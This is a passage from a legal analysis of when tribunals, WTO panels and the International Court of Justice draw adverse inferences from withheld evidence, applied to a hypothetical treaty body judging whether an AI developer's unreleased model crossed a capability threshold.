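The body could exclude only part of a document and, under Article 9(5), arrange "suitable confidentiality protection" for the rest. The commentary's examples include orders against further disclosure, redaction, and production to the other side's lawyers but not to their clients. In exceptional cases, the tribunal may need the document reviewed to judge an objection but think it should not see the document itself. Article 3(8) then lets it appoint an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, to read the document and report on the objection. If the tribunal upholds the objection, the expert may not reveal the contents to the tribunal or the other side. For Firm A, such an expert could confirm that a file contained a training method that rivals could copy, without revealing the method to the body's members.

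If the body upholds Firm A's objection, it makes no order for Firm A to disobey and so has no basis for an adverse inference. Van Houtte considers it inappropriate to presume that a party with a valid claim to confidentiality is hiding something harmful, and the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2018) likewise holds that a justified refusal rules out the inference. If the body rejects the objection, it has already decided that secrecy does not justify withholding the documents, or that protective arrangements address the concern. Firm A can then hardly cite the same secrecy as its reason for disobeying. Either way, the body would have to rule on the trade secret objection before it considered what the refusal proved.

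One tribunal accepted a confidentiality excuse that it had earlier rejected. In the arbitration behind *Dongwoo Mann+Hummel Co Ltd v Mann+Hummel GmbH* (2008), the claimant obtained an order for technical documents. The respondent objected that a contract with a third party required it to keep them confidential. The tribunal rejected the objection and confirmed its order, but the respondent still produced nothing. After hearing both sides on whether to draw an adverse inference, the tribunal decided that the confidentiality clause was a satisfactory excuse and drew none. The claimant lost and asked the Singapore High Court to set the award aside. Greenberg and Lautenschlager report that the court refused because the claimant had had every opportunity to argue for the inference, and a mistake about whether to draw it would not be a reason to interfere.

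The tribunal's two decisions can be reconciled. It may have thought that the documents were important enough to order, but that a party whose contract required it to keep them secret was probably not hiding damaging evidence. Firm A could make a similar argument about any records that its chip supplier or a customer required it to keep secret, but it would have more trouble making that argument about its own test results.

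### Sharpe's five conditions

The Rules give little guidance on when a tribunal should use its power to draw an adverse inference. Many writers rely on Jeremy Sharpe's 2006 article, *Drawing Adverse Inferences from the Non-production of Evidence*, which derives five conditions from the published awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. Greenberg and Lautenschlager found these conditions broadly consistent with the ICC awards, with some variation.

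The party that wants the inference must first produce all the corroborating evidence it can get. The body's investigators would have to gather the chip counts, the electricity records and the test results for Firm A's public models before asking the body to infer anything from what the firm withheld. They should also interview the former engineer themselves. In three of the ICC awards, the tribunal refused to draw an inference from a witness's absence because the party requesting it had never tried to call the witness, even though the witness was the other side's.

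A tribunal can draw an adverse inference only if the party refusing to produce evidence is able to produce it. It could therefore infer nothing from a developer's failure to provide results for a test the developer never ran. Tribunals have differed over records that a party says no longer exist. One ICC tribunal drew an inference against a company that lost emails when it replaced its computers, even though employees were ready to confirm the loss under oath. Greenberg and Lautenschlager call this decision harsh because the tribunal never asked whether deleting the emails had been reasonable. Another tribunal drew no inference for either side from the absence of a ship's logbook supposedly lost in a fire, reasoning that the logbook would also have contained facts useful to the party that lost it.

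This condition causes the most difficulty if the party before the body is State A. The IBA Rules let a tribunal ask a party to use its best efforts to obtain documents from an outsider, but van Houtte says that tribunals will normally draw no inference if the outsider refuses through no fault of the party. State A could say that it asked Firm A for the logs and the firm refused. That answer would be much less convincing if State A had a law allowing it to seize the logs and chose not to use it.

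The inference must be reasonable, consistent with the other evidence, and logically related to what the missing document would probably contain. In *Riahi v Iran* (2003), the claimant said that she had owned 510 bearer shares in an Iranian company before the government expropriated her husband's property. She asked the tribunal to infer this from Iran's failure to produce the company's share register. The tribunal refused because Iranian law did not require companies to record transfers of bearer shares in the register, so it might not have shown who owned them. The claimant also had not produced the share certificates or shown when she acquired the shares. Firm A's electricity bills have the same weakness because they reflect the size of a training run, not what the model can do.

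Ambiguous records fail this condition too. Van Houtte cites a 1959 decision of an Italian–American claims commission to show that a tribunal has no reason to choose one meaning for a missing document that could have meant many things. If Firm A's logs were ambiguous, the body would have to explain why it assumed the worst reading.

**Prima facie evidence.** Tribunals require some independent evidence of the fact in question but disagree about how much. In 2010 an ICC arbitrator asked for enough to establish the fact if nobody contradicted it. Greenberg and Lautenschlager object that a party with that much evidence would win without the inference. They would accept evidence that makes the fact plausible. Suppose the investigators know only the size of Firm A's training run and that the new model's public predecessor fell just short of the threshold. This probably would not prove that the new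 model had crossed the threshold, even if Firm A did not contest the evidence. But it does make a crossing plausible, so under the looser standard, Firm A's refusal could supply the rest of the proof.

**Notice.** The party that refuses must know, or have reason to know, that it is expected to produce evidence against the inference. Van Houtte wants tribunals also to tell the party exactly which inference they may draw, so that it can answer with other evidence. The body should therefore warn Firm A that it may infer from the missing March logs that the model can do most of a laboratory's research. The firm could then respond with results from another test, or let an outside evaluator run a new one. A warning of "appropriate inferences" would not tell the firm what it had to rebut. French law may demand less of tribunals. According to a note on Mondaq about a 2017 Paris Court of Appeal decision,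 a tribunal need not ask a party to explain why it failed to produce documents.

### Two awards against the party that refused

In ICC case 8694, which van Houtte quotes, company Y had given company X confidential information and accused X of misusing it in experiments on a new product. The case depended largely on whether X had begun the experiments before Y's manufacturing secrets became public, and only X's experiment and patent files could establish the date. X refused to produce them despite a formal request and a warning. In its 1996 award, the tribunal said it had no hesitation in inferring that X had started before three of the secrets became public. It also inferred that X had misappropriated Y's information in breach of their agreement.

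X's position was very similar to Firm A's, since only X had the records of its own research. But the tribunal already knew that X had received the information and worked on the product, so it mainly lacked a date. With Firm A, the body would know that the firm had trained a model but would have to infer what the model could do, which is a bigger step.

In *Feldman v Mexico* (2002), Marvin Feldman, an American whose company exported cigarettes from Mexico, complained under the North American Free Trade Agreement that the Mexican authorities had denied the company tax rebates while granting them to Mexican-owned competitors. Mexico had the competitors' tax records but did not produce them, citing taxpayer confidentiality. The tribunal had warned that it could draw inferences if a party did not comply with its requests. A majority inferred from Mexico's failure to produce the records that they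 would not have helped its case, and found that Mexico had discriminated against Feldman.

Mexico then asked an Ontario court to set aside the award, arguing that it had been unable to present its case. In the 2003 judgment that van Houtte quotes, the court held that Mexico had been able to present its case but had failed to rebut Feldman's prima facie evidence of discrimination.

If State A held copies of Firm A's test results and would not share them because of a domestic secrecy law, *Feldman* would be a close analogy. A treaty body could reasonably doubt whether a state should benefit from a secrecy law it wrote. But in *Feldman*, Mexico's tax authorities had the missing records in their own files. If only Firm A has the logs, State A may be silent only because it does not know what they contain.

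### What a tribunal may conclude

An inference under Article 9(6) is stronger than the Australian inference from *Jones v Dunkel* (1959). McInerney explains that the Australian inference is only that the missing evidence would not have helped the party. Under Article 9(6), the tribunal may infer that the evidence would have harmed the party. If Firm A's tests were inconclusive, the results would not have helped the firm, but they would not have shown that its model was over the threshold either. A body that drew only the weaker inference would therefore have one less reason to believe Firm A's denial, but no new evidence that the model was over the threshold.

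Even a harmful document may not prove the claim. Logs showing that Firm A's model was just below the threshold and improving fast would harm the firm by supporting close monitoring, but they would not support a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. To make that finding, the body would have to infer specifically that the logs showed a crossing.

Van Houtte argues that an inference can cover only the general content of a document, because the details would be guesswork. If a debtor withholds board minutes that supposedly acknowledge a debt, a tribunal can probably infer that the debtor owed something, but not how much. Similarly, when a party asked an ICC tribunal to calculate damages from a refusal to produce documents, the tribunal said the result would be "speculative and even arbitrary". This limit is a problem for a treaty with a numerical threshold. If the treaty requires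 a halt at a score of 80 on an agreed test, the body may be able to infer that Firm A's score was high, but it needs other evidence to decide whether the score was 75 or 85.

Greenberg and Lautenschlager distinguish inferences that add weight to an already complete case from those that fill a gap in the evidence. In one case based on an ICC award, a buyer received ten shipments of raw material, each with a report from the seller that its quality was good. The buyer mixed the first six with other material and sold them on before customers complained. It tested the last four and found them far below standard. There were also signs that the seller might have conspired with the laboratory to forge the reports. The seller disobeyed an order to produce the documents behind the reports, and the tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were defective, including the six that nobody could now test.

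The last four shipments were good evidence about the first six because the seller had promised that all ten would be of the same quality. The body would have much weaker evidence if it reasoned in the same way from Firm A's public models to its unreleased one, because Firm A is trying to make each model better than the last.

Gap-filling inferences are also uncommon. Parties asked for an inference 36 times in the 33 ICC awards. Tribunals drew one in 12 of those instances, and the inference decided the outcome in seven. In 20 of the 36, the tribunal said it could reach its conclusion without one. Tribunals were most receptive when the missing documents were specific. One tribunal refused to consider a request because the party had not said which inference it wanted about which fact.

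### Evidence or punishment

The most fundamental objection to Article 9(6) is that it presents a punishment for disobedience as an inference from evidence. Giabardo and Vergel Pérez Palma (2024), in *Exhibición de documentos y sanciones*, argue that a refusal to produce a document has no reliable connection to the facts in dispute. A party may withhold a document because it contains sensitive information or would invite a different lawsuit. They give the example of a video that would prove a doctor treated a patient carefully but would also reveal an extramarital affair. The doctor might prefer to lose the case than produce the video. If the tribunal then inferred that the doctor had been careless, its finding would be false.

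Giabardo and Vergel Pérez Palma would still let the doctor lose. They think arbitration needs the threat of losing, and would read Article 9(6) as a sanction when the tribunal has no evidence beyond the refusal. The party that refused would lose on the disputed point, but the tribunal would not say whether the alleged fact was true, and nobody could use the decision as evidence of that fact in a later case. English courts already do something similar when they exclude a party from the proceedings for disobeying a disclosure order and give judgment against it. In *Gambazzi*, which involved a Swiss lawyer whom an English court had excluded in this way, the European Court of Justice accepted in 2009 that such judgments can be compatible with European standards of fair procedure.

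Greenberg and Lautenschlager argue that the inference is indirect evidence, which the tribunal weighs with the rest, and not a sanction. In their view, the proper punishment for disobedience is an order to pay costs. The WTO's Appellate Body has also said that the inferences WTO panels draw are not punitive. Article 9(8) of the Rules gives this view some support because it deals separately with costs as a response to bad faith. But the IBA's commentary also lists the inferences in Articles 9(6) and 9(7) among the possible consequences of bad faith, and the Kluwer Arbitration Blog defends them as a way to enforce good faith.

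Sharpe's conditions are better support for the evidential view. If the aim were to punish disobedience, it would not matter whether the missing document would have shown the disputed fact. But in *Riahi*, the tribunal refused to draw the inference, even though Iran had not produced the register, because the register might have shown nothing useful. A tribunal that aimed to punish would also have no reason to require independent evidence from the party that benefits.

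The doctor example shows that a refusal can be weak evidence, but even weak evidence can count. Giabardo and Vergel Pérez Palma describe a tribunal with two witness statements that together fall just short of the standard of proof, and agree that an unexplained refusal could properly make up the difference. In the earlier illustrative figures for Firm A, the independent evidence plus an ordinary refusal would fall short of a 75 per cent standard, but the same evidence plus a refusal of protected access would well exceed it. When a tribunal has offered protective arrangements under Article 9(5), a refusal is closer to the second kind.

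The two sides disagree when the investigators have no evidence except the refusal. On the evidential view, the body could not make a threshold finding because the investigators lack the required prima facie evidence. Firm A could still lose on the punitive view, so critics of the inference would sometimes treat the firm more harshly than the inference's defenders would. A halt imposed for refusal alone would be hard to justify as a threshold finding, since the body would not have decided that the model had crossed the threshold. If the treaty's drafters want to halt training as a penalty for disobedience, they should say so in the treaty and decide whether State A should bear that penalty for a private firm's refusal.

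The threat may not be very effective in either form. Giabardo and Vergel Pérez Palma cite a 2012 survey in which practitioners said that arbitrators hesitate to draw inferences openly because the losing party might challenge the award. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* calls it unrealistic to rely on inferences as a systematic incentive to produce documents. Greenberg and Lautenschlager worry that parties will stop fearing the inference if tribunals keep avoiding the question. However, a leading treatise on ICC arbitration, quoted by Van Houtte, suggests that a party's obstinacy may shape the arbitrator's view of the whole case without ever appearing in the written reasons. If the international body did this, Firm A and State A could not challenge the inference because they would not know the body had drawn it.

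## How the WTO has treated refusals based on business confidentiality

World Trade Organization panels, which normally have three members, resemble the international body more closely than arbitrators do. The parties before them are governments, but the confidential evidence often comes from private companies. A panel must also publish its findings and the basic reasons for them, which makes it harder to rely on an undisclosed inference. Until December 2019, either side could appeal a panel's decision on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal. Most of the WTO's law on refusals comes from two Appellate Body reports.

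### The duty to answer

Article 13.1 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs WTO cases, allows a panel to seek information from any individual or body it thinks appropriate. The panel must tell a member's government before it approaches anyone within that member's jurisdiction. Members "should respond promptly and fully" to its requests. The panel may not reveal confidential information unless whoever provided it formally agrees.

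If the AI treaty copied this article, the international body could write to Firm A once it had told State A. But only State A would have a duty to reply, because the article requires members, not companies, to respond.

The WTO's Appellate Body explained that duty in *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999). Canada had argued that it was not legally bound to answer a panel's questions. The Appellate Body held that "should" expresses an obligation here. It reasoned that otherwise a government could control the fact-finding by deciding what the panel would see, and the other members' right to have their disputes resolved would become "an illusion and a vanity".

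The WTO's analytical index of rulings on Article 13 lists limits on a panel's power to seek information. A panel may not use that power to make the case for a complainant, and it does not have to look for facts that the parties have left out. These limits suit a judge between two governments. The international body would have its own investigators to look for such facts, so the limits would make sense only for the members who decide the case.

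### Canada's aircraft loan

Canada and Brazil both make regional aircraft, and in the late 1990s each accused the other of subsidising exports. Brazil's complaint covered loans by Canada's Export Development Corporation (EDC) to airlines that bought Canadian planes. Under WTO rules, a loan is a subsidy only if it confers a "benefit", which the panel took to mean better terms than the market would have offered.

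Brazil focused on one deal, the financing of planes for the airline ASA. It had ASA's published accounts, which did not show whether the terms were better than the market's. It also had a remark by a former EDC president that EDC lending gave Canadian exporters an "edge". Canada refused to provide details of its financing, first to Brazil and then to the panel.

Canada argued that the panel was not entitled to ask for the terms because Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case. It also argued that the terms were business confidential information and that the panel's special procedures did not protect such information well enough.

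The panel accepted neither excuse, but it drew no adverse inference. It said Brazil had not tried to show that the ASA loan was made at below-market rates, so there was too little basis for inferring a benefit. Brazil lost this part of its case and appealed.

The WTO's Appellate Body also rejected both of Canada's excuses. It reasoned that a panel may need the missing information to decide whether a prima facie case exists, and that a party that refuses because it sees no such case is judging its own dispute. On confidentiality, Canada had requested and drafted special procedures, the panel had adopted them with one change, and Canada did not appeal that decision. Canada also joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use the same procedures on appeal, which the Appellate Body found "curious" because Canada considered them inadequate.

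Firm A would have the same difficulty as Canada if it had helped to design the treaty's protected access and then called it unsafe. But the Appellate Body never examined whether the procedures would have protected Canada's information. If the international body imposed its own security arrangements on Firm A without consulting it, and Firm A objected that its information was likely to leak, *Canada – Aircraft* would not be grounds for rejecting that objection.

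The Appellate Body then held that panels may draw adverse inferences as part of their ordinary task of establishing facts. It cited the practice of other international courts, including the *Corfu Channel* judgment of the International Court of Justice. It described an adverse inference as a conclusion that a panel could reasonably reach from the facts before it, not a penalty for withholding information. In Canada's case, nothing suggested that the loan terms did not exist or were irrelevant. Canada had not denied having them, they were not public, and its excuses for withholding them had failed.

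These facts would satisfy several of Sharpe's conditions for arbitrators. But the Appellate Body required less independent evidence than Sharpe does. It said that panels may draw inferences even if the facts on record do not amount to a prima facie case, as long as those facts rationally support the inference. An international body that followed this reasoning could draw an inference against Firm A before its investigators had enough evidence to win without one.

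The Appellate Body said that if it had been deciding the case itself, it "might well have concluded" that Canada was hiding damaging information. But it could hear appeals only on points of law, and it did not think the panel had abused its discretion. It therefore upheld the finding that Brazil had not proved its claim, so Canada won on this point even though it had broken its duty to answer.

Brazil might have done better if it had argued earlier what it pointed out only on appeal, that the ASA lease ran for 16.5 years although an international arrangement on export credit allowed governments to offer at most 10. That would have given the panel a benchmark without any help from Canada. The Appellate Body refused to consider it because Brazil had not argued it before the panel and ruling on it would have required new facts. Firm A's investigators could make a similar mistake if they had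 a good estimate of the firm's training computation but never explained what models trained on that scale can usually do.

Canada's victory was not necessarily final. The Appellate Body noted that Brazil could bring a new complaint about EDC loans and use another provision to request the information. It also advised panels to warn parties expressly that a refusal might lead to inferences. A second complaint would be less helpful in Firm A's case, because the firm could finish training its model before the body reopened the case.

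### American wheat gluten data

In the next dispute, the panel gave such a warning, and the government still refused. In 1998 the United States limited imports of wheat gluten, a protein used in bread, for three years. WTO members may impose such a temporary limit, called a safeguard, when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The US International Trade Commission had found serious injury, but it replaced many figures in its public report with asterisks.

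The United States had only four producers of wheat gluten, so even industry totals could reveal one company's costs to its rivals. According to the WTO panel report *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Wheat Gluten* (2000), the US International Trade Commission withheld totals if the data came from one or two firms, if one firm accounted for 75 per cent of the total, or if two firms accounted for 90 per cent. Few companies train frontier AI models, so an average over three laboratories could also reveal a good deal about the largest.

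The European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the WTO, challenged the import limit. The panel asked for the missing tables on production costs and other matters. It adopted a procedure that let only named panel members, WTO staff and representatives of the two sides see the data. The panel could not print the data in its report but could state conclusions drawn from them.

The United States replied that its producers would agree only if the panel read the data in private and showed none of it to the European representatives. The panel could not accept this, because Article 18.1 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding prohibits either side from communicating with a panel about the case without the other.

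The panel then proposed a stricter procedure. Two American representatives would bring the documents to a room at the WTO in Geneva. The panel, two WTO staff and at most two Europeans would read them there, without making photocopies, and would destroy their notes when the case ended. The United States would not hand over the data on those terms either. The panel dropped the proposal and decided the case on the evidence it had, which it considered sufficient.

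The United States had a better excuse than Canada. The WTO's own Agreement on Safeguards forbids investigating authorities to disclose confidential information without permission from the company that supplied it. The panel found that the Commission had not broken WTO rules by leaving the figures out of its public report, but this did not settle whether the United States could also withhold them from the panel. The panel called this conflict of duties a "serious systemic issue", and the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that it needed attention but did not resolve it. State A would face the same conflict if it had promised developers secrecy in return for their reports. The AI treaty would have to specify whether the promise or the duty to answer prevails.

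On appeal, the Europeans argued that the panel should have drawn adverse inferences from the refusal. The Appellate Body deplored the conduct of the United States but rejected the argument. It called the refusal "an important fact", which a panel must weigh together with all the other relevant facts on record. A panel that looked only at the refusal would not make the objective assessment that WTO rules require.

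The Appellate Body also criticised the Europeans for being vague. It said a party appealing on this ground must at least identify the facts from which the panel should have drawn an inference, state the inference, and explain why failing to draw it was a legal error. The Europeans had said little more than that the inferences should have favoured them.

The Europeans won the case anyway. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion that the import limit was illegal, partly for different reasons and without drawing any adverse inference.

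The European Communities also won a point about the producers' confidential accounts. Producers make gluten and starch from the same flour on the same production line, so their reported profit or loss on gluten depends on how they divide the costs. In its report, the US International Trade Commission said only that it had carefully reviewed the producers' methods and found them appropriate. The panel accepted this after the United States explained the review more fully during the case. The Appellate Body reversed the panel because that explanation should have been in the Commission's published report. It added that the Commission could have described its review without disclosing any producer's figures.

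This suggests that the treaty could rely less on inferences if it required State A to publish a reasoned explanation of why it believes Firm A's model is below the threshold. If State A wrote only that it had reviewed the firm's tests and found them appropriate, the body could reject the explanation as inadequate without guessing what the tests showed. The rejection would not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but State A would have failed to meet a requirement it could have met without revealing trade secrets.

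### Turkish import certificates

In 2007 a panel did draw an inference from a refusal to provide evidence. Turkey required rice importers to obtain a certificate from its agriculture ministry. The United States complained that, for various periods from September 2003, the ministry had denied certificates for rice imported outside the lower-tariff quotas.

*Turkey – Measures Affecting the Importation of Rice* (USTR, 2006), the US trade representative's written reply to Turkey's defence, relies on letters rejecting importers' applications, documents from Turkish courts and internal "letters of acceptance", in which a senior ministry official recommended that the minister suspend certificates. Mamiya's Japanese commentary on the case, *トルコ－米の輸入に関する措置* (2007), notes that these letters mentioned stock levels and the protection of producers. A Turkish minister had also promised the Americans that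 certificates would be available from April 2006, which implied that they had not been available before.

Turkey answered that it had approved 2,242 certificates between 2003 and November 2006, or 95 per cent of applications. The panel asked for copies with the sensitive details blacked out. It also asked for 56 applications that officials had rejected, then approved after the importers resubmitted them. Turkey provided summaries and a list of rejected applications with reasons, but not the documents. It said that handing them over would violate a domestic criminal law on confidential information and that the officials responsible might face prosecution.

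Turkey offered to show the 56 applications to the panel and the WTO's staff, but not to the United States or the other governments taking part. The panel refused the offer because of the ban on one-sided communications. It also noted that Turkey had never asked for special procedures to protect the documents.

In *Turquía – Medidas que afectan a la importación de arroz* (2007, Spanish edition), the WTO panel first considered whether the United States had proved that Turkey restricted rice imports, and then turned to Turkey's rebuttal. It decided that the American evidence established a prima facie case. Because Turkey had produced no evidence to rebut that case and had withheld documents that only it possessed, the panel drew "appropriate inferences" and found that Turkey had restricted imports illegally.

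The panel had written "adverse inferences" in its draft, but it adopted milder wording at the request of the United States, which argued that the phrase appeared only in a special annex to the WTO's agreement on subsidies. The United States had itself refused to produce evidence in a dispute seven years earlier, and perhaps did not want the phrase to become more common. The change made no practical difference to Turkey.

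The inference mainly helped the panel dismiss Turkey's defence. Turkey had made a reassuring claim about its approvals but would not let anyone check it, so the panel gave the claim little weight. This modest use of an inference resembles the Australian one from *Jones v Dunkel*, and the body could treat Firm A's denial the same way. To make a threshold finding, the body would still need a prima facie case from its investigators, just as the panel needed one from the United States.

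Even in this case, the missing documents may not have mattered much. The panel later said that approving some certificates would not cancel out a decision to suspend them at other times, so Turkey might still have lost if it had produced all 2,242.

### Offers to show the evidence to the panel alone

The United States and Turkey both offered to show the judges evidence that they would withhold from the other side. Such an offer should weaken the inference drawn from a refusal, because a party willing to show its records to the judges seems worried about rivals or leaks rather than about what the records would prove.

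Suppose, again for illustration, that 30 per cent of innocent firms would offer to show their records privately to the international body's members, but only 10 per cent of firms over the threshold would. The likelihood ratio of the offer is then 0.1/0.3, or one-third. If Firm A makes the offer, a 20 per cent chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to about 8 per cent.

But the calculation works only if the body can accept the offer. Governments in WTO disputes can predict from Article 18.1 that a panel will decline. If the treaty had the same ban, a firm over the threshold could make the offer without risking an inspection of its records. Firms on both sides of the threshold would then have the same reason to make it, so it would prove nothing. If the treaty allowed private inspection in some cases, the offer would be better evidence, because the body could accept it and inspect the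 records.

The ban makes sense because a party cannot challenge evidence it has not seen, and the Europeans might have found errors in the American cost data that the panel missed. The two sides in that dispute represented competing producers, so the American companies had some reason to worry about what the European representatives would learn. Firm A would face the body's own investigators, who do not compete with it. It could reasonably object to an investigator on loan from a rival country's government, but the body could replace that person without excluding the whole team. If the firm objected to everyone, the body might use an independent expert of the kind the IBA Rules allow.

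### Evidence in private hands

In all three disputes, the government already had the evidence. The lender in the Canadian case was a state corporation, the US Commission had collected the producers' accounts, and the Turkish ministry had the import files. None of the rulings shows what a panel should infer when a government has never seen the documents, which may be State A's situation.

In a later and more comparable dispute, several countries challenged Australia's law on plain packaging for tobacco, and each side wanted data behind the other's studies. According to the WTO's analytical index, the Dominican Republic handed over part of what Australia wanted, but said it needed a formal ruling from the panel to get the rest from private companies and other bodies. The panel made the request in November 2014, and the Dominican Republic delivered the data about three weeks later.

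State A might likewise be willing to help but unable to persuade Firm A without an official demand. The body should therefore send that demand before drawing any conclusion from State A's silence.

The tobacco panel was also cautious about assuming what a government could obtain. When Ukraine and the Dominican Republic asked for data from research that the Australian government had funded, the panel declined to request the data from Australia. It was not persuaded that public funding gave the government possession of the data or direct access to them, and the two countries had not shown that they had tried asking the research institutions. By the same reasoning, a research grant or a government contract would not show that State A had Firm A's test logs. A regulation requiring the firm to file them with the government would be much better evidence.

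Private parties can also attach conditions that make their evidence unusable. In a dispute over American copyright law, arbitrators asked US organisations that manage copyrights for information. One supplied some, but wanted its lawyer to check "any proposed public document" before publication. The arbitrators realised that this could include their award, so they refused to let an outsider review it in advance and decided not to use the information. An outside evaluator can accept such terms, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions, if the alternative is to see nothing. An international body that let Firm A edit a threshold finding would have trouble convincing others that the finding was its own.

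### A rule that tells panels to infer

The special annex that the Americans mentioned in the rice dispute is Annex V of the WTO's subsidies agreement. It covers subsidies that are illegal only if they seriously harm another member's interests, and sets up a separate procedure for gathering evidence of that harm. The WTO's report on the Canadian loans quotes the main provisions.

Under paragraph 6, if a government does not cooperate, the complaining government presents its case using the evidence it has and the facts of the non-cooperation. The panel may fill gaps with the "best information otherwise available", an approach similar to the "facts available" rules in anti-dumping and subsidy investigations. Under paragraph 7, the panel "should draw adverse inferences from instances of non-cooperation by any party". If "should" expresses a duty here, as it does in Article 13.1, a panel has much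 less freedom to draw no inference, as the Canadian panel did.

Annex V also protects the party that refuses. Under paragraph 8, before the panel draws an inference or uses substitute information, it must consider advice from the official who ran the evidence-gathering on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to answer them. This would help Firm A if the investigators had asked for its entire archive with a week's notice.

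However, under paragraph 9, the panel should not ordinarily ask later for information that would help a party if that party's unreasonable refusal kept it off the record. A developer under such a rule could not withhold its logs, wait to see how strong the other evidence was, and then count on producing the favourable ones.

The Appellate Body used Annex V to support its ruling in *Canada – Aircraft*. It saw no reason why panels should be able to draw inferences about subsidies that are illegal only if they cause harm, but not about export subsidies, which are banned outright. It extended this power to all panels, but did not say that they should all use it as Annex V directs.

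In a dispute over American subsidies for large civil aircraft, the WTO's analytical index reports that the two sides could not agree on whether to start an Annex V procedure or on how to transfer information from the procedure in an earlier case. The Europeans asked the panel to use its general power under Article 13 to obtain the missing evidence. The panel declined, saying that it did not consider it appropriate to use that power to make up for the parties' failure to agree.

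The Appellate Body ruled that the panel was wrong to refuse to seek the information, because the refusal denied the Europeans a fair opportunity to produce the evidence they needed for a prima facie case. It also ruled that an Annex V procedure starts automatically on request once a panel exists, so the other government cannot block it by withholding consent.

It said that a panel deciding whether to ask for evidence should consider factors such as who has the information, whether there is another reasonable way to get it, why the party has not produced it, and whether it is likely to be necessary for a proper decision. These factors would favor asking for Firm A's test logs.

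The aircraft dispute shows a practical weakness in a rule like paragraph 7. A panel can draw an inference from a refusal only if somebody has requested the evidence. If State A could delay the request by disputing who should make it and under what procedure, even a strict instruction to draw inferences would have no effect. The treaty should let the body's investigators send their first request without State A's consent.

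### The inference in practice, and after the Appellate Body

Malskyy's *A Legal Notion of Adverse Inference in WTO Case Law* describes the inference as rare. The power to draw one has been clear since 1999, but the panels in the Canadian and gluten disputes drew none. Brazil lost the first dispute, and the Europeans won the second. In the rice dispute, the United States had a prima facie case before the panel drew any inference. These are only three cases, and the threat of an inference may have persuaded other governments to hand over documents. Still, in none of the three did a panel use an inference to fill a large gap in the evidence, which a threshold finding against Firm A might require.

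In the WTO's analytical index, current to December 2024, the entries on a member's duty to answer a panel still come only from the 1999 and 2000 appeals. The index is selective and omits the rice dispute from that part. But the Appellate Body has been unable to develop the law further since December 2019, when the United States' blocking of appointments left it with too few members to hear new appeals.

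Appellate Body reports still have influence. Some governments now agree to send appeals to arbitrators under Article 25 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, and the arbitrators' 2022 award in a case about Turkish pharmaceuticals cited Appellate Body reports. Arbitrators could therefore follow *Canada – Aircraft* and *US – Wheat Gluten* in a new dispute about withheld evidence. They could also answer questions the Appellate Body left open, such as when a refusal is so suspicious that a panel must draw an inference. But their answers would not have the authority of rulings by the permanent Appellate Body, which every member expected panels to follow.

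Without such an agreement, the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The panel's report is not binding while the appeal is pending, which could be indefinitely. A government that withheld evidence and lost because of an adverse inference could therefore escape the consequences. If a panel wrongly refused to draw such an inference, the complainant would have nobody to correct the mistake.

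An AI treaty that allowed appeals would need to prevent this. If State A could suspend a threshold finding by appealing to a court with no judges, Firm A could withhold its records and continue its training run. The treaty could require training to stop during an appeal, but if the finding was wrong and the appeal never ended, the firm would lose a lawful project. Appointing substitute judges automatically when governments fail to agree on new ones would avoid both problems.

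## How the International Court of Justice and weapons inspectors treat withheld evidence

A government that loses a WTO case because it withheld evidence might have to change a tariff or a loan programme. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, may have to decide whether a state committed genocide, and weapons inspectors may have to judge whether a government is secretly building a bomb. A mistaken finding in these cases can do much more harm, and the party withholding evidence is usually a state that nobody can search.

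### Taking note of a refusal

Article 49 of the Court's Statute allows the judges to call on either side to produce any document or supply any explanation, even before the hearings begin. If a party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The article specifies no further consequence, and it neither requires nor forbids the judges to infer that the document would have harmed that party's case.

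Under Article 53, a state that fails to appear does not automatically lose, because the Court must still satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law. If the AI treaty copied these two articles, the international body would record Firm A's refusal and then have to decide for itself what the refusal proved.

### Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania, which replied that the British ships had violated its sovereignty. That claim depended partly on why the ships were there.

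The Court asked for the ships' orders, a document labelled XCU. Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. In its 1949 judgment, the Court said it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events showed. The ships' guns had been in their normal peacetime position, and the Court held that the passage was lawful. The Court ruled against Britain over a later minesweeping operation in the same waters, but the secret orders were not needed to prove that claim.

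The Court treated Albania differently. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The judges held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself show that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

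The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania had watched the strait closely, and its coastal guns had fired at British warships that May. The Court's naval experts visited the coast and concluded that ordinary lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. The Court found that Albania must have known of the minefield and should have warned the ships.

In *Corfu Channel*, the Court based its decisive inferences on the geography of the strait and Albania's conduct. It drew no inference from the documents Britain withheld, although the WTO's Appellate Body later cited the case in support of adverse inferences.

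State A controls the territory where Firm A trains its model, just as Albania controlled its waters. Under *Corfu Channel*, that control alone would not show that State A knew what the model could do. If State A had officials stationed in the laboratory or received the firm's test results every week, that would be evidence of knowledge, as the lookouts were in Albania's case. Without such access, the comparison is weak, because nobody can see a model's capabilities from outside the building.

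### Serbia's redacted papers

Bosnia made a similar request for secret documents in its case against Serbia, which it accused of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. It wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body that controlled the Yugoslav army. Serbia had given the minutes to the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on condition that sensitive passages stayed secret. Bosnia had only the redacted version and asked the International Court of Justice to obtain the full one.

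The Court declined, and pointed out in its 2007 judgment that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's records. The Court added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions, but it announced none.

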